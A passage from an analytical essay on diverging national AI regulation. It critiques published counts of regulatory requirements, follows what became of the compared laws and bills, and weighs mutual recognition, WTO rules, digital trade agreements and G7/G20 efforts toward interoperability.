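If each requirement counted at most once per jurisdiction, the total could not exceed 74 × 7, or 518. The other published figures bring that ceiling down further. Three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions. "Over a third" of 74 means that at least 25 appear in no more than two, and the remaining 46 appear in at most six. The largest possible total is then

$$3 \times 7 + 46 \times 6 + 25 \times 2 = 347.$$

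So at least 397 of the 744, more than half, are repeats within a jurisdiction. Some arise because China and the United States have three rulebooks each. But counting each requirement once per rulebook would give at most 643, so the staff must also have counted some requirements more than once within a single text. The 744 is best read as a count of tagged passages, to which a legislature adds five if it repeats a duty in five articles, but perhaps only one if it states the duty once and refers back to it.

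This also affects the percentages. Fritz and Giardini calculate the shares of the policy areas from the 744. If they calculated the shares of the five principles the same way, the "over 40 percent" for accountability in the EU partly reflects how the AI Act's drafters laid out their text.

The counts of how many jurisdictions use a requirement don't have this problem, but the finding that only three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions can exaggerate how much the rules differ. If each jurisdiction had chosen 60 percent of the 74 requirements at random, it would share about 60 percent of its requirements with any other jurisdiction, but only about two requirements would appear in all seven. A single short bill can also keep the number down, because any requirement it leaves out can't appear in all seven.

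The finding that over a third of the requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions is stronger evidence. In the same random example, fewer than a tenth would be that rare, so the rulebooks do contain many requirements that hardly any other jurisdiction has adopted. The number depends partly on the taxonomy, because splitting a broad requirement into three narrow ones makes each rarer, and merging them makes the rulebooks look more alike.

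A rare requirement does not necessarily conflict with other rules either. If only South Korea requires a particular report, a company has to write it to operate there but does not have to change anything elsewhere. The count gives equal weight to that report and to a requirement to redesign the product, and does not measure whether anyone enforces either.

The comparison counts bills and voluntary texts the same as law. It treats Biden's order as a watermarking rule because the order told the Secretary of Commerce and the White House budget office to prepare a report and guidance on the subject, while China's regulations required companies to label content. Counting bills and voluntary texts alongside law also makes the rulebooks look more alike in places. For example, the United States is listed among the seven jurisdictions with a non-discrimination requirement because of texts that companies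 did not have to follow.

Some of the published totals are also inconsistent. The main report gives 74 requirements, the ProMarket article 70 and the handbook 80. Giardini and Fritz count "over 600" AI developments since January 2023, but a page by Fritz and Giardini, revised two days earlier, gives the same number since January 2021. The first start date implies about 33 developments a month and the second about 14. This doesn't affect the comparison of the rulebooks, but it makes the 600 figure unreliable for measuring how fast governments are making AI rules.

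### What became of the eleven texts

Several of the texts never became law or have since lost their standing.

| Text compared in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| China: three regulations | Still in force, with new labelling rules added in 2025 |
| EU: AI Act | Taking effect in stages, with some parts softened and delayed |
| South Korea: bill | A general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 |
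| Brazil: bill | The main AI bill has passed the Senate but not the Chamber of Deputies |
| Argentina: bill | AI bills remain before the Chamber of Deputies |
| Canada: AI and Data Act | Lapsed |
| United States: executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| United States: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Has had no White House backing since Biden left office |
| United States: NIST framework | Still available for voluntary use |

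South Korea's legislature merged several competing bills into its law, so the text the staff coded is not the one companies now have to follow. The law was enacted in January 2025 and took effect a year later, according to PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*. Canada's bill died when Parliament's session ended, while Brazil's was still advancing in May 2026, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, lists Brazil's as Bill 2338/2023, along with a 2025 Argentine bill that would create a federal AI council. Just Security writes that the European Commission has used a package called the Digital Omnibus to "soften and delay parts of" the EU AI Act.

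Of the seven jurisdictions, only China, the EU and South Korea now have binding AI laws at the national or EU level. A company active in all seven therefore has fewer AI duties than it would if every bill in the 2024 comparison had passed. It may still have duties under American state law, which the comparison left out. CLaiRK's library now includes several Californian AI laws and a bill on frontier models that California's governor vetoed.

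Evenett and Fritz treat a missing law as heterogeneity, so the end of Canada's bill and of Biden's order would count as more divergence, even though both left companies with less to comply with.

Governments outside the seven have kept writing their own rules. Japan's AI law took effect in June 2025 and Vietnam's in March 2026, and PPC Land stresses how sharply the new Asian laws differ. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, from the University of California's IGCC, describes South Korea's law as a comprehensive statute whose details the government sets by decree, and Japan's as a law to promote AI. IGCC also sees some convergence because the two countries' AI safety institutes take part in the same international work, though this cooperation between experts doesn't make the two laws more alike.

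In 2024, Giardini and colleagues predicted that the room for new approaches would shrink as companies and governments turned to China, the EU and the United States for models. So far this has not happened. The United States has dropped two of its three texts, the EU is loosening its own, and Asian legislatures have taken their own approaches. This supports the claim that governments are not coordinating but weakens the claim that they had to act before a few large markets determined which approach others would follow.

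The seven jurisdictions were a small sample. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, updated in January 2026, covers more than two dozen, including Britain, India and Japan.

### Classifying laws instead of counting provisions

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) instead classifies five texts as wholes: the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order, Canada's AI and Data Act, China's generative AI measures and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023. It compares whether they regulate the technology or its uses, cover the whole economy or particular sectors, and intervene before or after harm occurs. It also compares how they are enforced, how much say outside groups have, and how developed each country's other digital laws are.

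Two of these questions address gaps in the count of requirements. The question about enforcement separates a law with fines from a framework that companies may ignore. The question about other digital laws would bring in the Digital Services Act, which would help explain why the AI Act has few rules on content. But a company couldn't use this classification to find out whether it must watermark an image in Brazil, which it could learn from Digital Policy Alert's tags in a few minutes. The 2025 mapping is out of date in the same way as the 2024 one, since only two of its five texts, the European and the Chinese, are now binding.

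Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, combine parts of both methods. They survey the main requirements of AI laws and the uses those laws target, and they also record enforcement. They cover the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, and also look at South Korea.

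## Interoperability as the remedy, and the forums that could deliver it

In a 2023 essay, Evenett and colleagues propose two aims for governments that stop short of identical rules, which they consider too ambitious. The first, regulatory coherence, means avoiding inconsistent or conflicting requirements. The second, regulatory interoperability, goes further by adding "some kind of mutual recognition mechanism", so that a firm that has complied with one country's rules can operate in another without starting again.

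### What governments would have to give up

| Aim | What governments do | What a firm still does abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Remove contradictions between their rules | Complies separately in each country |
| Interoperability through mutual recognition | Accept compliance with one another's rules | Meets any duties that the recognition leaves out |
| Harmonisation | Adopt the same rules | May have to prove compliance to each authority again |

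The table lists the aims from least to most ambitious. Coherence lets a government keep most of its own rules and all of its own checks. Mutual recognition requires it to give up some checks and trust a foreign authority to enforce the law properly. Harmonisation requires it to give up the choice of rule. But mutual recognition can save a firm more than harmonisation does. A firm may need only one approval if ten countries with different AI laws recognise one another's approvals, whereas it still files ten applications if the countries pass the same law and each insists on its own approval.

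Goods trade also has a weaker kind of recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results but not each other's rules. A European laboratory can certify that a telephone meets American requirements, which saves the manufacturer a second round of testing. In digital policy, the EU's adequacy decisions are a one-sided form of recognition, because the EU alone judges whether another country's data protection is good enough. The Schrems II ruling showed that a court can cancel such a decision with immediate effect.

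Fritz and Giardini use "interoperability" more loosely in their ProMarket article. They call a universal AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable, and describe interoperability as building "bridges" between different regulatory environments, without saying that a bridge must include mutual recognition. *Data Governance Regulation in the G20* (Fritz and Giardini, 2023) had earlier listed mutual recognition, internationally accepted certification and data standards, and shared principles as ways to build such bridges. These are far from equivalent, since governments already share principles on AI and their rulebooks still diverged.

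Other reports define interoperability even more loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), funded by Google's charitable arm, treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), excludes identical rules from its definition but includes both mutual recognition and harmonisation. A government can therefore endorse interoperability without promising to accept other governments' approvals.

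### The Singapore–US crosswalk

Fritz and Giardini's example of a bridge is a crosswalk between AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the American NIST framework. Companies use AI Verify to test their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. The NIST framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The crosswalk shows which items in one framework correspond to items in the other. A company that has recorded how it tests a model for bias under AI Verify can look up which parts of the NIST framework the record helps to satisfy.

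But both frameworks are voluntary, so there is no legal compliance for either country to recognise. Even if both were law, the crosswalk would only show which duties are related. It wouldn't oblige an authority in one country to accept a test done for the other. Suppose both laws required companies to test hiring tools for bias. If a company had tested its tool on data about Singaporean applicants, an American authority could reasonably ask for a test on American ones.

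In the earlier invented example, a firm needed 2.5 million in revenue to break even in a new market if it started from scratch, and 0.5 million with recognition. If a crosswalk saved a fifth of the compliance cost, the firm would still need 2 million.

Crosswalks are still useful preparation, because officials can't sensibly accept foreign compliance until they know what it covers. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares documentation requirements across eight frameworks for purposes like this, and Digital Policy Alert's software does similar matching for whole rulebooks. After the matching, a government must still decide whether to accept compliance with another country's rules.

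### Why the WTO's services rules miss heterogeneity

Trade law is one way to put pressure on governments to take that step. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to services delivered electronically, and Evenett and colleagues examine four of its duties:

- A member must not treat one trading partner's services worse than similar services from another.
- In the sectors it has listed, it must not treat foreign services worse than domestic ones.
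- It must administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially.
- It must not use six types of market access barrier, such as a cap on the number of suppliers, beyond those it has reserved the right to keep.

A WTO panel can apply all four by looking at one country, but this isn't enough. For example, the EU and India can set different breach-reporting deadlines while each applies its own equally to domestic and foreign firms. Neither has discriminated, so a firm that struggles to comply with both has no violation to point to.

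A rule that breaks one of these duties might still be allowed under the GATS's general exceptions, which cover purposes that include protecting privacy. Evenett and colleagues think governments could realistically justify many even-handed digital rules under these exceptions. No WTO case had tested this for data protection when they wrote. The agreement also allows members to recognise foreign standards and licences, but doesn't require them to.

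### Borrowing from the rules on goods

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards and to restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate purpose. A country can break the agreement without discriminating, for example by holding every manufacturer to the same safety rule when a less restrictive rule would keep people just as safe.

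The TBT Agreement covers goods, and Evenett and colleagues want similar principles for services. A government with an unusual rule on labelling AI output would then have to explain why an international standard was inadequate. This is the most promising part of their legal argument, because it directly addresses rules that are even-handed but differ needlessly from those in other countries.

Copying the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) into services law would promote coherence, but it would do less to resolve serious disagreements. Members would first have to agree on a standard, and the TBT lets a member depart from one that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. Members also need only give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent to their own, so mutual recognition would still require separate agreements.

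Trade negotiators would also need the support of regulators, which Evenett and Fritz recall them lacking on two occasions. At the start of the WTO's Doha Round, some members proposed common rules on competition law, aimed mainly at cartels. Competition officials in leading Western jurisdictions distrusted their own trade colleagues and sided with the developing countries that opposed the idea. Around the time of the failed talks on a transatlantic trade agreement, EU data protection authorities said they were unconvinced by the assurances behind a new data transfer deal with the United States. They reserved the right to prosecute firms under national law, which undermined the legal certainty the deal was supposed to provide.

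Evenett and Fritz conclude that international talks have to keep the confidence of national regulators. That will be harder for AI than for competition or privacy alone, because more authorities are involved.

### Digital trade agreements and the risk of blocs

Governments that want to move faster than the WTO have signed digital trade agreements. Some are chapters of wider treaties, such as the trans-Pacific CPTPP. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore started, is a standalone agreement. Singapore and Australia added digital rules to their existing trade agreement.

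These commitments have become firmer. Evenett and Fritz used a University of Lucerne database to compare trade agreements that took effect in 2001–2011 with those of 2012–2022. The share with a binding ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions rose from 27.6 to 74.7 percent, and the share with binding limits on data localisation rose from zero to 22.7 percent. But none of the provisions on newer subjects, including AI, was binding.

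The progress is real but mostly concerns duties on digital products and policies that are fragmentary by design. Evenett and colleagues find the agreements too weak to address heterogeneity. The agreements reuse the WTO's non-discrimination duties, worded so loosely that each signatory can apply them in its own way. The CPTPP also permits exceptions to its data rules for any "legitimate public policy objective". Negotiators chose open wording because it made agreement easier, so narrower commitments would probably attract fewer signatories.

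A digital trade agreement's commitments cover only its signatories, so it can also move the barrier from national borders to the border of the group. Morita-Jaeger, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability of Data Governance Regimes*, warn that the number of agreements has itself become a complication. Evenett and colleagues don't think the agreements form a tangle yet, because the texts overlap a good deal. They want mutual recognition between agreements, more participation by the large economies, and notification to the WTO so that outsiders can see what the signatories have promised.

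### The WTO agreement on e-commerce

In 2022, Evenett and Fritz urged governments to finish an e-commerce agreement among willing WTO members and then begin something more ambitious. Four years later, governments have finished the text of the e-commerce agreement, but it is not yet in force.

Around 90 members took part in the negotiations, which ended in 2024, according to ABS News Service's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* (2026). The participants asked the WTO's General Council in February and December 2025 to add the text to the organisation's treaties. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the Council could not reach consensus. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, 66 members decided to go ahead under interim arrangements. They account for about 70 percent of global trade, according to eTrade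 for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). In June they were aiming for the agreement to enter into force in mid-2027.

The United States stayed out, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the initiative in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026). WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14* calls the result a "halfway house" that has puzzled lawyers, because the members wrote the agreement for the WTO but will apply it outside the organization. The conference also failed to renew the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, in place since 1998. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over the length of the extension. The 66 have promised not to charge one another such duties.

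The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) lists the agreement's other subjects as digital trade facilitation, consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection. None of these would make one country accept another's AI documentation. Governments needed almost nine years to get this far on electronic payments and customs duties, so the WTO is unlikely to deliver recognition of AI compliance soon.

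### What Digital Policy Alert asked for, and what the G7 and G20 did

The main recommendations from Evenett, Fritz and Giardini do not appeal directly to the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, or the larger G20, though both would seem natural places to ask for interoperable AI rules. In 2022, Evenett and Fritz addressed officials "around the globe" and named the WTO, regional trade agreements and the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. They thought it too early to judge the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. The 2023 essay is about the WTO and digital trade agreements. In their report on G20 data rules, Fritz and Giardini direct their requests to domestic regulators and trade negotiators, and use the G20 as a list of countries to compare. For AI, Giardini and Fritz call for international coordination, with the OECD's principles as the common starting point.

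Digital Policy Alert monitors the G7, and its tracker includes an entry for the *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. B7's *Digital Regulatory Interoperability* (2025), from the G7's official business group, is more direct and recommends that the G7 promote interoperability through aligned technical standards and flexible governance.

Two years earlier, at Hiroshima in 2023, G7 leaders had stressed the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" while accepting that members' approaches might vary, according to the text in CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*. The ministers' action plan (G7, 2023) proposed work with the OECD and others on metrics and tools. Common metrics could eventually help one regulator trust another's tests, but the plan did not commit any member to trusting them.

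Since then, attention has shifted towards AI adoption. Marconi's *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* credits the Canadian presidency with a statement on AI for prosperity, support for adoption by small firms, and further work on the voluntary Hiroshima code. On 29 May 2026, under the French presidency, ministers adopted a vision document on the opportunities of open AI and a "shared language" for it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* (2026). Shared terms, like a crosswalk, make laws easier to compare but do little more. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* adds that the ministers reaffirmed support for "Data Free Flow with Trust", the G7's long-standing slogan on cross-border data.

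The G20 did less. The chair's statement in G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), issued in Cape Town on 29 September 2025, reaffirms the G20 AI principles of 2019 and encourages "interoperable data arrangements", but it doesn't call for interoperability between AI rules. Its nearest equivalent is a commitment to foster consensus-based frameworks for evaluating and auditing AI systems, which could be valuable if regulators later agreed to rely on the same audits.

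The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement* (Nair, 2026) reports that a ministerial meeting in North Carolina endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which favour existing sector-specific rules over broad new regulation. Nair is an AI writer for the news site Forkast, so this account is weaker evidence than an official text. If it is right, the G20 has endorsed one approach to AI rules without connecting it to the others.

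The prospects are not obviously better for 2027, when the United States will chair the G7 (G7 Research Group, 2025). *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) described Washington as opposed to multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial advantage.

### Benign fragmentation

All this assumes that governments should want to reduce the differences between their rules. In *AI regulation* and a shorter article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe "benign fragmentation", in which countries keep rules that suit their own citizens while firms trade across borders. This is possible if compliance is cheap and firms don't depend heavily on scale. In consumer protection, their example, American and European rules differ, but companies sell many of the same products in both places with different warranties and disclosures.

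Labelling AI images differently for China and the EU is a small adjustment, like changing a warranty leaflet. A rule that forced a company to train a separate model would be much more expensive to follow, because the company could no longer spread the cost of training across as many markets. The case for interoperability is therefore much stronger for rules that would require separate models than for labelling rules.

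Variety can also produce better rules. Digital Policy Alert held a session on fragmentation at a United Nations trade event in December 2023. According to the automated summary in Digital Watch's *The State of Digital Fragmentation* (2023), the trade lawyer Katrin Kuhlmann told the session that fragmentation was a sign that countries were engaging with the problem. Her examples included New Zealand's consultation of indigenous communities and Singapore's regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision. She saw international law as a framework within which countries could tailor their own systems, and she did not oppose interoperability.

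### Whether governments diverge by accident

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that fragmentation is here to stay and that companies should learn to navigate it. This view is largely compatible with interoperability, because mutual recognition assumes that rules will keep differing and would be one of the more useful ways to manage the differences.

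Researchers disagree about why governments' AI rules diverge. Fritz and Giardini describe governments as regulating "in blind flight", without a common language or set of facts. If that is the main cause, a good database should help. Lancieri and colleagues instead expect governments to diverge on purpose, to protect their own industries and keep control of data and computing power, while cooperating selectively with allies. *Digital Disintegration* similarly describes "techno-blocs", alliances that coordinate the governance of AI infrastructure outside established international institutions. Better comparisons of national rules will not persuade a government to change rules it uses to keep rivals out.

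Regulatory fragmentation is probably partly accidental and partly deliberate. Differences between incident-report forms look accidental, and governments would give up little by adopting a shared template. Controls on training data or foreign models look deliberate. Interoperability has its best chance with the accidental differences, so it would probably remedy only part of the digital economy's fragmentation.

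### Costs in the ledger, benefits outside it

Evenett and Fritz write that they do not question the right to regulate. But they rate a rule's fragmentation risk on three dimensions, none of which measures the harm the rule prevents, so a useless privacy rule and an effective one could receive the same score.

Trade law has a similar bias. It treats privacy as an exception that a government has to justify, and Evenett and colleagues cite the breadth of these exceptions as one reason the agreements fail to reduce heterogeneity. A data protection authority might find an agreement acceptable only because its exceptions are broad. At the 2023 session, Pilar Fajarnes Garces of the UN trade body UNCTAD argued that data governance should extend beyond the trade regime because data also involves privacy and human rights. In *From Fragmentation to Impact*, Naidu and Danish (2025) want developing countries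 to preserve "national policy space" and warn that the number of overlapping forums reduces these countries' participation.

A fairer test would compare the two sides. Let $B$ be the benefit of a rule to a country's people, and let $D$ now be the cost of divergence to everyone affected. The country's own version is worth keeping if

$$B_{\text{own}} - B_{\text{aligned}} > D.$$

Even a small $D$ is waste if an aligned rule would protect people just as well, but a large $D$ may be acceptable if the national rule prevents serious harm that the aligned one would allow. Economists can also estimate some of the benefits, as the OECD and WTO did for trust in their simulation of data rules.

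Mutual recognition also puts the benefits of regulation at risk, because firms could seek approval in the most lenient country of a group and sell in all the others. That country might welcome the business. *AI regulation* describes Ireland's past appeal to technology companies within the EU this way. Governments can limit the risk by recognising only regimes with comparable protection and enforcement, which is presumably why Evenett and colleagues want recognition between regimes that are already coherent. Checking that regimes are comparable takes staff and expertise, and Lara and Rossini, in *Enhancing Legal And Jurisdictional Interoperability For Artificial Intelligence*, name resource constraints and capacity gaps among the obstacles for the Global South.

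### Wanting both variety and alignment

Giardini and Fritz call divergence an opportunity for governments to learn from each other. They also say that interoperability is urgent because AI rulemaking is still young. These aims are in tension, since governments that align early have less chance to find out which rules work.

Governments could agree on definitions, incident-report forms and testing methods, while each decides which uses of AI to restrict and how strictly. Common forms and tests would also help governments learn from one another, because results from different countries would be easier to compare.

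Full mutual recognition is harder to combine with regulatory experiments. If Brazil accepted products approved under Korean, European and Singaporean rules, Brazilians would use AI systems that follow four different sets of rules, and officials would struggle to tell what Brazil's own rules had achieved. A government might reasonably delay recognizing foreign approvals in the areas where it most wants to test its own rules.

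Giardini and Fritz are also mostly thinking of learning from legal texts, such as by borrowing a well-drafted list of information rights. A legislator can do that as soon as a bill is published. To learn whether the rule helped anyone, officials need evidence on accidents, complaints and enforcement after it takes effect, and comparing legal provisions doesn't provide that evidence.
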